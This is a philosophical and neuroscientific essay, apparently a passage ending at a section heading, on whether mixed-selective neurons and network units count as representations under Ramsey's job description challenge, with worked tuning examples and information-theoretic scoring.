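# Are mixed-selective units representations? The job description challenge applied to neurons and network units that respond to combinations

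## Background: neurons that respond to combinations, and what calling them representations means

Many neurons, and many units in artificial neural networks, respond to combinations of conditions. For example, a cell in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, a brain region that matters for following rules, may fire for a picture when the animal is working under one rule but barely react to the same picture under another. Neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity. They also tend to say that such a cell represents something, perhaps the picture, the rule, or the combination of the two. Whether it does depends on what a representation is as well as on what the cell does. On a minimal understanding, a representation is an internal state that stands in for something and plays a role in the system because it stands in for that thing. There is disagreement about what else is required.

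Asaad, Rainer and Miller (2000), in *Task-Specific Neural Activity in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded a cell of this kind. Two monkeys alternated between three tasks, two of which used the same pair of pictures. In the "associative" task, the monkey had to learn which picture called for an eye movement to the left and which to the right. In the "object" task, the monkey had to remember a picture and then look at its match when two choices appeared. The tasks came in blocks of 100 to 200 trials, with no explicit signal to indicate the current task. The cell responded well to one of the pictures during the associative task, but not to the same picture in the same place on the screen during the object task.

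### From tuning to representation

To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter presents a set of conditions repeatedly, counts the neuron's electrical impulses, or spikes, in a fixed time window, and averages the counts for each condition. The pattern of average firing rates across conditions is the neuron's tuning. Asaad and colleagues used a 600-millisecond window starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, to allow time for the visual signal to reach the prefrontal cortex. They then ran an analysis of variance on each cell. This statistical test separates the effect of the picture, the effect of the task, and the interaction of the two, which is any change in the picture's effect from one task to another.

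Of 305 cells not preselected for responsiveness, just over half distinguished the two pictures in the same way whatever the task. Another 84 (27.5%) showed an interaction between picture and task in at least one period of the trial. The cell that responded to a picture in only one task is an extreme case in this second group. For most cells, the task changed the strength of the response but did not eliminate it.

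A difference between blocks of trials can come from slow drift in the recording or a change in where the animal is looking. Asaad and colleagues therefore ran each task at least twice per session and checked eye position in one of the monkeys. Eye position differed between the two picture tasks in most of the sessions they examined, but the average difference was only 0.16 degrees, which is small compared with the patch of the visual field that prefrontal cells typically respond to, about 10 degrees across. So the task dependence is probably real. It is also reliable, according to Earl Miller, one of the experimenters. Trafton, in *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, quotes him as saying that these neurons always behave the same way in the same context.

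Such an experiment establishes covariation, a statistical dependence between a unit's activity and some condition. Researchers often infer representation from covariation without comment. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, describe this as the common reading of a typical experiment, in which activity that correlates with a stimulus is taken to represent it. In the prefrontal study, for example, Asaad and colleagues show that the current task influences firing, then write that this suggests "the formal demands of behavior are represented within PF [prefrontal cortex] activity".

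Some researchers who infer representation from covariation may not mean much by "represents". *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, which discusses survey studies of researchers, concludes that neuroscientists and psychologists care mainly about internal states that depend causally on outside stimuli. The people surveyed agreed little on whether brain activity that correlates with a stimulus "is about" or "represents" it. If "represents" only means "depends on", the inference is harmless, but the word adds nothing to the tuning data.

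Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) defend the concept of representation because it links the information that the brain processes to the world, and so helps to explain what the brain does at a functional level. Covariation alone seems too weak a criterion for that purpose. The essay *What are we talking about?* points out that activity even in early sensory areas correlates with an animal's actions, choices and engagement, and asks whether all of this activity contributes to what the animal decides. Baker and colleagues list correlation as the first of four criteria for representation. The philosopher William Ramsey presses the point hardest with his job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a physical state a representation to explain how it functions as one in the system that contains it.

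### Vehicle, content and status

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that does the representing, such as ink on a map or a rate of 40 spikes a second in a certain cell. The content is what the vehicle represents, for example that the river runs east of the town or that picture A is on the screen. To say that a neuron represents a picture is to pick out a vehicle and assign it a content, and either part of the claim can be wrong. The vehicle might actually be the joint activity of a thousand cells, or the content might be the movement required in response to the picture.

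A prior question is whether the state is a representation at all. This question of representational status is separate from the question of content. Archaeologists have good reason to regard the Linear A tablets of Minoan Crete as writing, so their status is fairly secure, though nobody can yet read them. Tree rings have an obvious candidate for content, since the number of rings in a trunk closely tracks the tree's age. But nothing in the tree uses the rings as a record, and few people would say that the tree represents its age.

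The first problem mixed selectivity raises is about content, or what a cell represents. Suppose a cell fires for picture A under one rule and for picture B under another. It may be hard to find a phrase for what the cell is about, and several phrases may fit the data equally well, in which case the tuning alone leaves the content indeterminate. The cell could still be a representation. But tidy tuning isn't enough to make a cell a representation, since tree rings correspond neatly to a tree's age and that doesn't make them representations. A theory of what makes a state a representation usually helps explain what fixes its content, so the two questions are connected. Still, someone can object to the content assigned to a neuron without objecting to calling the neuron a representation.

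### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons into three kinds. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several, and its firing rate is a weighted sum of their separate effects. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity also responds to several, but its firing rate cannot be written as such a sum.

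A made-up example with two pictures and two rules shows the difference. The first digit of each condition gives the picture (1 for A, 0 for B), and the second gives the rule (1 for associative, 0 for matching). The entries are spikes per second.

| Kind of selectivity | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

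The first neuron fires 20 extra spikes for picture A, whatever the rule. The second fires 20 extra for picture A and 10 extra for the associative rule, whichever picture is showing. The third stays at its resting rate of 10 unless picture A and the associative rule occur together.

No sum gives the rates in the third row. A sum would make the rate in each condition equal to a baseline, plus *p* if the picture is A, plus *q* if the rule is the associative one. The baseline must be 10, because that is the rate in condition 00. The rate is also 10 in conditions 10 and 01, so *p* and *q* are both zero. The sum then predicts a rate of 10 in condition 11, but the neuron fires at 40.

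For any additive neuron, the rates in 00 and 11 must add up to the same total as the rates in 01 and 10. The totals match in the first row (40 and 40) and the second (50 and 50), but not in the third (50 and 20). Even the additive formula that best fits the third row, by least squares, is off by 7.5 spikes a second in every condition. It lacks a term for the product of the two variables. With *P* and *R* standing for the two digits, the rate is exactly 10 + 30 × *P* × *R*. When the data are noisy, Tye and colleagues explain, researchers fit a regression with and without such product terms, and call the neuron nonlinear if the terms significantly improve the prediction of its firing on data held back from the fit.

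Averaging can disguise a neuron like the third. Its average firing rate across rules is 25 for picture A and 10 for picture B, so an experimenter who looked only at those figures would call it a picture cell. Averaged over pictures, it looks like a rule cell. An experimenter who ran only the matching task would see it fire at 10 for both pictures and might drop it from the analysis. The neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano recalls in The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life* that it was once normal to count the neurons that responded to the cue and ignore the rest.

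Whether a neuron counts as mixed-selective also depends on which variables the experimenter has chosen. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has mixed selectivity relative to those two variables, but if its firing rate follows the total amount of praise, one can equally well call it purely selective for praise. In an example from *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022), a neuron that mixes the size of a reward with its probability might count as unmixed if the chosen variable is the value of an action.

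Researchers are less certain how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is than its fame suggests. Tye and colleagues hold that pure selectivity is the exception in much of the cortex, but mixed selectivity can also be linear. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, but more in the prefrontal one.

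### Populations as points, and linear readouts

Neurons do not act alone, and much of the recent work describes them together. Take a population of *N* neurons and give each neuron an axis, marked off in spikes a second. The activity of the whole population in one condition is then a single point in a space of *N* dimensions. If the three neurons in the table make up the population, the four conditions become four points:

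- 00 is (10, 10, 10)
- 01 is (10, 20, 10)
- 10 is (30, 30, 10)
- 11 is (30, 40, 40)

If the third neuron were additive like the other two, the points would lie in one plane, as the corners of a parallelogram. Its extra response in the last condition lifts one corner out of the plane, so the points form a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions instead of two. Kaufman and colleagues note that the number of dimensions, unlike the label "mixed", does not depend on how the experimenter describes the conditions.

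A linear readout is a simple model of how a cell further along might use such a population. It multiplies each neuron's rate by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, the weights and threshold define a flat boundary, and the readout fires for conditions on one side of it. A readout for the picture is easy to construct here by giving the first neuron a weight of 1 and the others 0, and setting the threshold at 20.

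The rule takes slightly more thought, since no neuron in the table is purely selective for it. But the second neuron's rate minus the first neuron's is 0, 10, 0 and 10 across the four conditions. Weights of −1, 1 and 0 with a threshold of 5 therefore give a readout that fires whenever the associative rule is in force. The information about the rule is available from the pair of neurons although neither is a "rule neuron". (What the third neuron adds for a readout is a matter of the computational uses of mixing.)

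The term "linear readout" is used for two different things. Experimenters fit linear readouts, usually called decoders, to recorded data to test whether a variable can be recovered from a population's activity. A real downstream neuron may also compute something close to a weighted sum with a threshold. A successful decoder shows that a downstream neuron could extract the variable if it had suitable connections, but not that any neuron has them.

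### The same vocabulary for artificial networks

A unit in an artificial neural network typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. A researcher can measure the unit's tuning by feeding the network different inputs.

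This recipe produces both kinds of mixing. If the inputs are the two digits from the table, a unit with weights 20 and 10 and a constant of 10 has activations of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which match the linear row exactly. A unit with weights 30 and 30 and a constant of −30 has totals of −30, 0, 0 and 30. Setting the negative total to zero gives activations of 0, 0, 0 and 30, which match the nonlinear row without its resting rate of 10. Conjunctive responses of this sort need no special design, and Tye and colleagues call mixed selectivity in artificial networks almost unavoidable when a unit's inputs carry different signals.

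Researchers have found mixed selectivity in networks trained on a task. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network (one whose units feed back on each other over time) trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. About 21.6% of its units were selective for both the task rule and the stimulus.

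Artificial networks do differ from brains in one respect that matters for evidence. A researcher can inspect every weight in the network, and can set any unit to any value and watch what changes. Questions about what happens downstream of a unit, which in a monkey call for difficult experiments, are at least open to direct test. The conceptual difficulty is the same in both. A complete table of activations still leaves open whether the unit is a representation, and someone who wants to decide that has the following questions to answer, roughly in this order:

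1. What must a state do in a system to count as a representation, and why might reliable response to a condition fall short?
2. How much can a unit's responses establish on their own?
3. Is the unit only a computational resource, useful because it mixes its inputs and whatever it happens to respond to?
4. Does anything downstream use the unit's activity, and for what?
5. Does the unit belong to a structure whose internal relations mirror relations in the domain?
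6. Is the single unit the right vehicle to judge, or is the population?
7. Does the verdict state a fact about the system, or does it give theorists a convenient way to describe it?

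## What the job description challenge demands, and why a receptor fails it

In the mid-1980s William Ramsey was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where researchers were building connectionist models, forerunners of today's artificial neural networks, and calling the units inside them representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey recalls that when he asked how the units functioned as representations, he often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" The book argues that they could be doing something quite different. In Ramsey's view, the classical computational theory of the mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of internal symbols, had a real use for representations. Neuroscientists and network modellers then kept the word for states that do another job, much as Copernicus kept the solid spheres that had carried the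 stars around the Earth, even though the stars no longer moved in his theory.

### Function and content

The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, treats representational status as a matter of function, separate from the question of what gives a state its content. For example, the position of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, which explains why the needle indicates north rather than, say, the temperature. But the compass functions as a representation because people look at the needle to find out which way they are facing. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what people use a compass for.

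Most philosophical theories of representation are about content, which they ground in causal links, lawful dependence or evolutionary function. Ramsey thinks writers often mistake such a theory for a complete account of representation. He considers it more urgent for working scientists to explain how a state functions as a representation. Modellers can leave philosophers to explain how a state got its content, but they have no good reason to call a model representational unless they can show that some state in it serves as a representation.

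To meet the job description challenge, an account of function must explain, in physical or computational terms, how the system uses the state and how the state's having content is relevant to that use. Ramsey deliberately leaves "relevant" vague at this stage. On many theories, a state's content depends on its history or on things far away, and it is hard to see how such facts could affect what happens inside a head.

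He compares this to a biologist who claims that some structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it works as one, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. The structure may be real and important, but the biologist has described a sponge rather than something that moves material from one place to another, as a pump must. The claim that the prefrontal cell described earlier represents a picture under a rule is open to the same objection if its only support is that the cell fires for that picture under that rule.

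The challenge is hard to meet because everyday representations, such as maps and road signs, have users with minds who can read them. Ramsey suggests that driftwood that happens to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Nobody inside the brain reads the neurons, and a theorist who puts an inner reader there has to explain how that reader understands what it reads. So the account must describe how a representation is used without assuming a user who already has a mind.

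### Two constraints on an answer

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the challenge to states that steer behaviour, such as motor commands. She draws two constraints from Ramsey's discussion. Her Pre-Theoretic Constraint requires that what scientists call representations have something recognisably in common with what we ordinarily think of as representations, such as maps, memories and compass needles. Her Goldilocks Constraint requires the standard to be neither too demanding nor so weak that representations are everywhere.

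Ramsey thinks a scientific notion of representation must stay connected to the everyday one, because otherwise a theorist could make any theory representational by redefining the word. He points out that anyone could settle whether machines are conscious by defining consciousness as electrical activity, but nobody would be impressed. He also imagines a theorist who claims that "representations" cause most illnesses, but who uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. Viruses and bacteria do explain illness, but they explain it as infectious agents, and calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey therefore requires that a state do its explanatory work "qua representation", that is, in virtue of being one.

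Ramsey thinks the everyday notion of representation is a loose cluster of features with no common essence, and that attempts to define it precisely let in too much. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. Ramsey objects that his digestion takes in a cold beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, but the beer surely does not designate his lunch. He therefore works out what a state does in its system and asks whether people would recognise that as representing, instead of applying a definition. He concedes that this takes a judgement call. His argument can be no firmer than these judgements, and some of his opponents attack them.

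The Goldilocks Constraint rules out accounts of representation that are too strong or too weak. An account is too strong, in Ramsey's sense, if it leaves the main thing unexplained, for instance by relying on an inner interpreter. Ward adds that the standard should not exclude states that scientists usefully regard as representations. Ramsey worries more about accounts that are too weak. He asks readers to imagine a purely mechanical theory of some mental capacity, with no representations in it. The theory would still need internal states that respond to particular inputs. If responding to an input were enough to represent it, this theory would be representational, and so would nearly every other theory. No discovery about the brain could then count against the claim that minds use representations.

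### The argument against receptors

A receptor is a state that a theorist calls a representation of some condition solely because that condition regularly and reliably activates it. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges are a standard example. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists two more from Ramsey's discussion: cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap.

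1. A state is a representation only if it functions as one, which requires that its having a content be relevant to what it does in the system.
2. The receptor notion offers a single ground for calling a state a representation of some condition, namely that the condition reliably activates the state.
3. Many states meet this standard and do not function as representations.
4. So meeting the standard is not enough to make a state a representation.
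5. Where theorists call neurons or network units representations on this ground, an account of what triggers them and what they trigger in turn leaves nothing for content to explain.
6. So these theories, despite their vocabulary, posit causal mediators or relay switches and not representations.

Step 3 rests on examples, some stronger than others. Iron rusts when water and oxygen are present, yet rust does not represent them. This counts against covariation alone as a basis for representation, but a defender can answer that neurons have a purpose and rust does not. That answer does not work for the immune system, which responds reliably to infections and evolved to do so. Yet, as Ward relates the argument, we would not say that its function is to represent infections. Some readers may hesitate here, since immunologists talk naturally of recognition and memory.

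The clearest example is the firing pin of a gun. Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that the pin reliably mediates between the pull of the trigger and the discharge of the round, and that gunmakers put it there for that reason. It therefore meets even the stricter standard of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who requires a state to have been built into the system because of what it depends on, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

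The same example shows that mixed selectivity does not help. Suppose that the gun has a safety catch, so the pin strikes only when the trigger is pulled and the catch is in the firing position. The pin then has nonlinear mixed selectivity, in the same pattern as the third neuron in the earlier table, but it is no more a representation than before. A unit that responds to a combination is a receptor for that combination. If reliable activation does not make a state a representation of one condition, it does not make it a representation of two conditions together. Mixing does not count against a unit either, because the argument applies however many variables the triggering condition involves.

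Steps 1 to 4 establish only that being a receptor isn't sufficient for being a representation. Some receptors could still be representations for a further reason. To conclude that most of neuroscience and network modelling is not representational, Ramsey needs step 5, which he supports by looking at how theorists describe the states they posit. This is a good way to criticise a theory, but it gives weaker evidence about neurons, which may do more than the theories mention. Ramsey accepts this, and regards it as an open empirical question whether the brain uses representations in its various psychological processes.

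### How the label can mislead

Ramsey believes that scientists who call receptors representations are doing something more serious than misusing a word, because they also credit receptors with what normally goes along with being a representation. He compares them to someone who thinks that dogs are a kind of cat and so expects the wrong things of dogs, rather than to someone learning English who thinks that "dog" is the word for cats.

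The chief example is error. Because representations can be false, a theorist who posits them seems to have a ready explanation of why a system sometimes does the wrong thing. Suppose that the prefrontal cell fires during a matching trial, when it is usually quiet, and the monkey then looks the wrong way. These observations don't show whether the firing contributed to the eye movement, or whether it did so by standing in for a rule. Saying that the cell "misrepresented" the current rule and that the monkey acted on the false representation makes it easy to skip both questions.

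The confusion can affect whole theories as well as single cells. In the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey blames it for deep misconceptions about what kind of theory the newer accounts of cognition are. Psychologists generally say their field broke with behaviourism by replacing chains of stimulus and response with internal representations. If many of these supposed representations are really relays, the break was smaller than it looks. Ramsey points out that the behaviourist Clark Hull had already posited internal states that mediate between stimulus and response, without needing to call them representations.

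### What Ramsey accepts

Ramsey thinks that two notions from the classical computational theory meet the challenge. One covers the inputs and outputs of the smaller computations that make up a larger one. If a device multiplies by repeated addition, for example, the inputs and outputs of its adding part must stand for numbers, or we couldn't explain how that part contributes to multiplication. The other notion, S-representation, covers the elements of an internal model that a system uses to deal with what it models. Ramsey rejects the receptor notion, along with the idea that a network's whole set of connections "tacitly" represents what the network knows how to do.

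### Disputes over the demand

Sprevak agrees that a state can satisfy Dretske's conditions without being a representation, as the firing pin does, and he praises Ramsey for showing it. But he objects that Ramsey, who separates function from content, has to allow that reliable activation might fix what a state is about while something else makes it a representation. Sprevak thinks this is the normal situation in neuroscience. Researchers treat an edge detector as part of the animal's wider model of its surroundings, rather than as an isolated switch. In that model, the cell's activity serves as a surrogate for an edge in the world, and researchers use this role to explain the animal's success at dealing with edges. A receptor with such a role would do what Ramsey asks of a representation.

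Ramsey can grant nearly all of this. The surrogate role would then be what makes a cell a representation, and a researcher would have to show that a given cell has that role. Neuroscientists' assumptions about what an edge detector is part of aren't evidence that it does, because Ramsey questions precisely their habit of treating such cells as representations. Sprevak does weaken step 5, though. The step cannot hold for a whole discipline at once, because a content-based description may explain something further about some cells but not others.

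Akagi defends the scientists in another way. He notices that they don't call firing pins representations, so the crude receptor notion can't be the rule they follow. He proposes that they count a state as representing a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes the state, and if the state belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. By "organism" he means anything that the scientist sees as having goals and as using internal mechanisms to behave in ways that promote them. Frogs easily fit this description, while guns hardly fit it at all. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, falls in between, so Akagi expects people to be unsure whether its sensor states represent cans.

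On this view, calling something a representation has a modest use. Edge cells in the visual cortex, for example, both consume glucose and detect boundaries, and calling them representations of edges identifies which description matters for explaining what the animal does. Akagi admits that his rule classifies as representations many states that Ramsey would call causal relays.

Akagi says he is describing when scientists ascribe representations, not what representations are, so his account doesn't answer Ramsey's question. Ramsey had already set aside the question of whether a system can be described in representational terms, because any system can be. Even a rock can be described as acting on a belief that it should keep very still. He can add that a frog's fly cell and a firing pin might do the same kind of job, and that the frog merely looks more like something with a mind. This problem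 is pressing for artificial networks. Two researchers could agree on every weight and activation in a network and still disagree about whether a unit in it represents anything, because one of them finds it natural to think of the network as having goals. Akagi's rule explains their disagreement but gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, rejects the everyday constraint itself. He treats representation as a theoretical posit like any other in science. He thinks theorists may stipulate what relates a state to its content, and should judge the stipulation by whether models that use this relation account for the data on intelligent behaviour. If the relation lacks some feature of the ordinary notion, that counts against it only if the models fail as a result. Rupert accepts that stipulation has limits, since a term can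 drift so far from its old meaning that it no longer refers to the same thing, but he expects scientists to work out those limits case by case.

He then gives three conditions under which a detector becomes a mental representation:

- It plays an explanatory role in an architecture whose interacting parts account for intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly through its representation-like capacities, for example by making a difference to behaviour that concerns the very things the theory assigns as its content.
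- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as backpropagation of error, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in proportion to their share in its mistakes.

The firing pin and rust both fail the conditions on architecture and processing. A unit in a trained network may pass all three conditions. Rupert takes no position on whether detectors outside minds are representations, and says his proposal is compatible even with representation not being a general kind.

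Ramsey can reply by pointing to the theorist of disease, whose posits also explained the data. If describing the same unit as a relay predicts the same behaviour, the model's success is no reason to prefer the word "representation". He could also say that two of Rupert's conditions concern where a detector sits and how it got there, and that a relay is still a relay when learning has installed it in a brain. Only the condition about guiding behaviour concerns the detector's job, and a relay might meet that one too, since a firing pin affects what happens when someone pulls the trigger. Rupert can answer that sciences often classify things by their place in a larger system, and that Ramsey's sense of what counts as "the same job" is one more everyday intuition.

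The two agree more about mixed-selective units than this exchange suggests. Rupert agrees that a unit is not a mental representation merely because the information it carries gives it some explanatory role. To apply his conditions to the prefrontal cell, a researcher would need evidence that its firing helps guide how the monkey responds to the picture and the rule.

### If the everyday constraint goes

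There are respectable reasons to loosen the tie to ordinary usage. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, observe that we understand representation through external, conventional cases such as language, maps and diagrams, and that many difficulties arise when people apply assumptions about these cases to brains and AI systems. Without the tie to ordinary usage, Ramsey's cases lose much of their force, because a theorist can accept the consequence that Ramsey finds absurd. Artiga (2026) describes liberal views on which detectors can be genuine representations. A detector, in this sense, is a mechanism that a specific stimulus typically triggers and that causes a particular effect downstream. Artiga has defended such a view himself for internal states of animals, plants and bacteria, and he includes the Venus flytrap.

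The distinction between function and content survives, because it does not depend on how people ordinarily talk. The demand that the label "representation" explain something also survives. Ward notes that one can state the challenge without assuming that representations are real, by asking what properties a state must have for it to be useful to regard that state as a representation. Even a theorist who counts every relay as a representation will want to distinguish relays whose content helps explain the system's behaviour from those for which a list of causes and effects is enough.

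The warning about borrowed assumptions also still applies, and becomes stronger. The everyday notion of representation is the source of the ideas that the prefrontal cell can be mistaken and that it stands in for the rule when the monkey chooses where to look. A neuroscientist who has given up that notion, and uses "represents" to mean only "depends on", needs separate evidence for each idea.

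## What a unit's responses alone can establish

A mixed-selective unit looks like an easy target for Ramsey's argument against receptors. Carried over to such units, the argument runs:

1. Covariation with a condition does not by itself give a unit a representational role.
2. A mixed-selective unit has only covariation, and with a condition that nobody would have named without recording from the unit.
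3. So a mixed-selective unit has no representational role.

Ramsey's firing pin example supports the first premise, but the second is ambiguous. As a claim about the unit, it is a guess, because the prefrontal cell sends spikes to other cells and the recordings don't show what those cells do with them. As a claim about the evidence, it is true of the tuning data described so far, but it supports only a weaker conclusion. The version of the argument worth defending is this weaker one, which concludes that the unit's responses give no reason to credit it with a representational role.

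The argument doesn't depend on the words about naming, since it also applies to edge detectors. But those words probably account for much of its persuasiveness, because "picture A under the associative rule" sounds contrived next to "an edge".

### A missing role and an unclear content

The complaint that nobody can say what a mixed-selective unit represents is about the unit's content, not its role. That complaint can be right even if the unit does function as a representation.

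In research on number, scientists can agree that the brain uses certain activity and still disagree about what it represents. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, represents numerosity, the number of things in a collection. Magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impairs people's processing of numerosity, and monkeys stopped responding to numerosity when experimenters used a drug to inactivate number-sensitive neurons there. So the brain evidently uses this activity when an animal deals with number. But in one imaging study, the number that a patch of parietal cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items, so the activity may represent a mixture of numerical and spatial size and not number as such.

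Conversely, a unit can track a precise condition without affecting anything. An example is a unit in a random network that is on when exactly one of two conditions holds, but whose outgoing connections have been deleted. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that some theories of representation that look like rivals are complementary because they address different aspects of representation. If so, a theory that gave every mixed-selective unit a precise content would still need a companion theory of what the units do.

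### How many patterns there are

Suppose an experimenter varies three things, each with two values: the picture, the rule, and whether the reward on offer is large or small. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. A unit that is simply on or off in each condition can have any of 2⁸ = 256 response patterns:

- 2 are constant (always on or always off).
- 6 are pure, since the unit can follow any of the three variables and can be on for either of its values.
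- 248 are mixed.

All 248 are nonlinear in the strict sense. If two variables had separate effects that added up, the unit would need at least three levels of activity, but it has only two.

A single artificial unit that takes a weighted sum of the three inputs and applies a threshold can produce only 104 of the 256 patterns, and 96 of those are mixed. The other 152 require at least one more layer of units between the inputs and the output. They include the patterns in which the unit is on when exactly one of two conditions holds. With a fourth variable, there are 65,536 patterns, of which only 8 are pure.

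Real neurons fire at graded rates and with noise, so these figures are not estimates of how common mixing is in a brain. But the count does show that it means little for a unit to covary with some combination. Each of the 254 patterns that aren't constant picks out a condition, the set of cases in which the unit is on. A unit with random weights will therefore track some condition perfectly unless it happens to be constant. It would be more informative to find a pattern that somebody had predicted, or one that occurs much more often than random wiring would produce it.

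Baker and colleagues make the same point about brains. They write that neural activity is sure to correspond statistically to many things that it does not represent. Their example is animals that flee from a dark, expanding shape. The neural activity correlates best with a pattern of light, but researchers widely assume that the animal represents something dangerous, because a pattern of light is not itself a threat.

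### Scoring a unit on four dimensions

Neuroscientists have better tools than a bare finding of covariation. Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about representation into four dimensions, which they call sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They define the first three with two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H, measures uncertainty about it in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1. The mutual information between two variables, I, is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar means "given". With *s* for the feature of interest, *n* for some other feature, and *r* for the neural response:

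- Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s). This is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r). This is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
- Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). This equals 1 if the other feature makes no further difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

All three run from 0 to 1. For example, the nonlinear mixed neuron from the background table fires at 40 spikes a second for picture A under the associative rule and at 10 otherwise. This example assumes that the four conditions are equally common and that there is no noise. The neuron fires at 40 a quarter of the time, so H(r) is about 0.81 bits. The picture has an entropy of 1 bit. If the picture is B, the rate is always 10. If it is A, the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.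 Knowing the picture therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the rate, and the mutual information is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

| Candidate feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 (to the rule) |
| Rule | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 (to the picture) |
| Picture and rule as a pair | 0.41 | 1 | not applicable |
| Whether picture A and the associative rule occur together | 1 | 1 | 1 (to both) |

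Without noise, the combination fully determines the response, so the formula for the last invariance score gives zero divided by zero and the score needs a convention. Pohl and colleagues count a similar case as 1. This is reasonable because adding any noise unrelated to the conditions makes the score exactly 1.

On these figures, the neuron is a poor candidate for representing either the picture or the rule, but a perfect candidate for representing their combination. Pohl and colleagues allow that one response can represent two features separately if a different aspect of the response carries each one. In the primary visual cortex, for example, overall activity depends on contrast, while the relative activity of differently tuned neurons indicates orientation at any contrast. But the response of a single neuron with only two firing rates has just one such aspect, so it cannot represent the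 picture and the rule separately in this way.

A neuron with a low invariance score may still represent a feature. Pohl and colleagues point out that the brain might represent a feature only when a task requires it, and in that case the neuron's response should change with the task. That explanation doesn't fit the prefrontal cell very well, because in both tasks the monkey needed to know which picture it had seen.

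The scores also depend on the mix of trials. If the associative rule is in force on nine trials out of ten, the same neuron's sensitivity to the picture rises from 0.31 to 0.76. If the experimenter runs only associative trials, sensitivity and specificity both rise to 1, and the neuron looks like a perfect picture cell. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar problem with apples. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. They recommend varying the two independently, but this only helps with features the experimenter has thought of.

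Any noise-free unit that isn't constant can match the perfect scores in the bottom row. If researchers define the feature as "being in one of the conditions in which this unit is on", the unit scores 1 on all three measures. All 254 patterns in the count pass this way. So if researchers choose the feature after seeing the data, the three scores can't distinguish a representation from a random unit.

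Pohl and colleagues seem to overlook this in one of their own examples. They consider a response that occurs when exactly one of two features is present (exclusive or). Its sensitivity to each feature alone is 0, and so is its invariance. Its sensitivity to one feature *given* the other is 1, so the response depends on a combination. They then score the response against the exclusive-or feature, get 1 throughout, and conclude that it represents that feature. But nothing in the example receives the response, so the calculation identifies only the content the response would have if it were a representation. Elsewhere, Pohl and colleagues say that they are systematising how neuroscientists study representations, not settling what a representation is, and the example is easier to defend on that reading.

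The example leaves out functionality. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for this, because whether a response is used is a causal question and the other measures are statistical. In their apple example, a person decides whether to eat an apple on the basis of activity in one brain area, and some of that activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in processing ripeness. The neighbouring activity carries information about ripeness and correlates with the person's decision. If it were an exact copy, it would have the same scores for sensitivity, specificity and invariance. An experimenter has to interfere with the two areas to find out which one the decision depends on. Experimenters have done this kind of test in a part of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to motion. When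 they stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

So of the four dimensions, only functionality bears directly on whether a unit has a role. Functionality may still not be enough for Ramsey to count the unit as a representation, since a firing pin also passes on what it receives without representing anything.

### Why more recordings would not settle it

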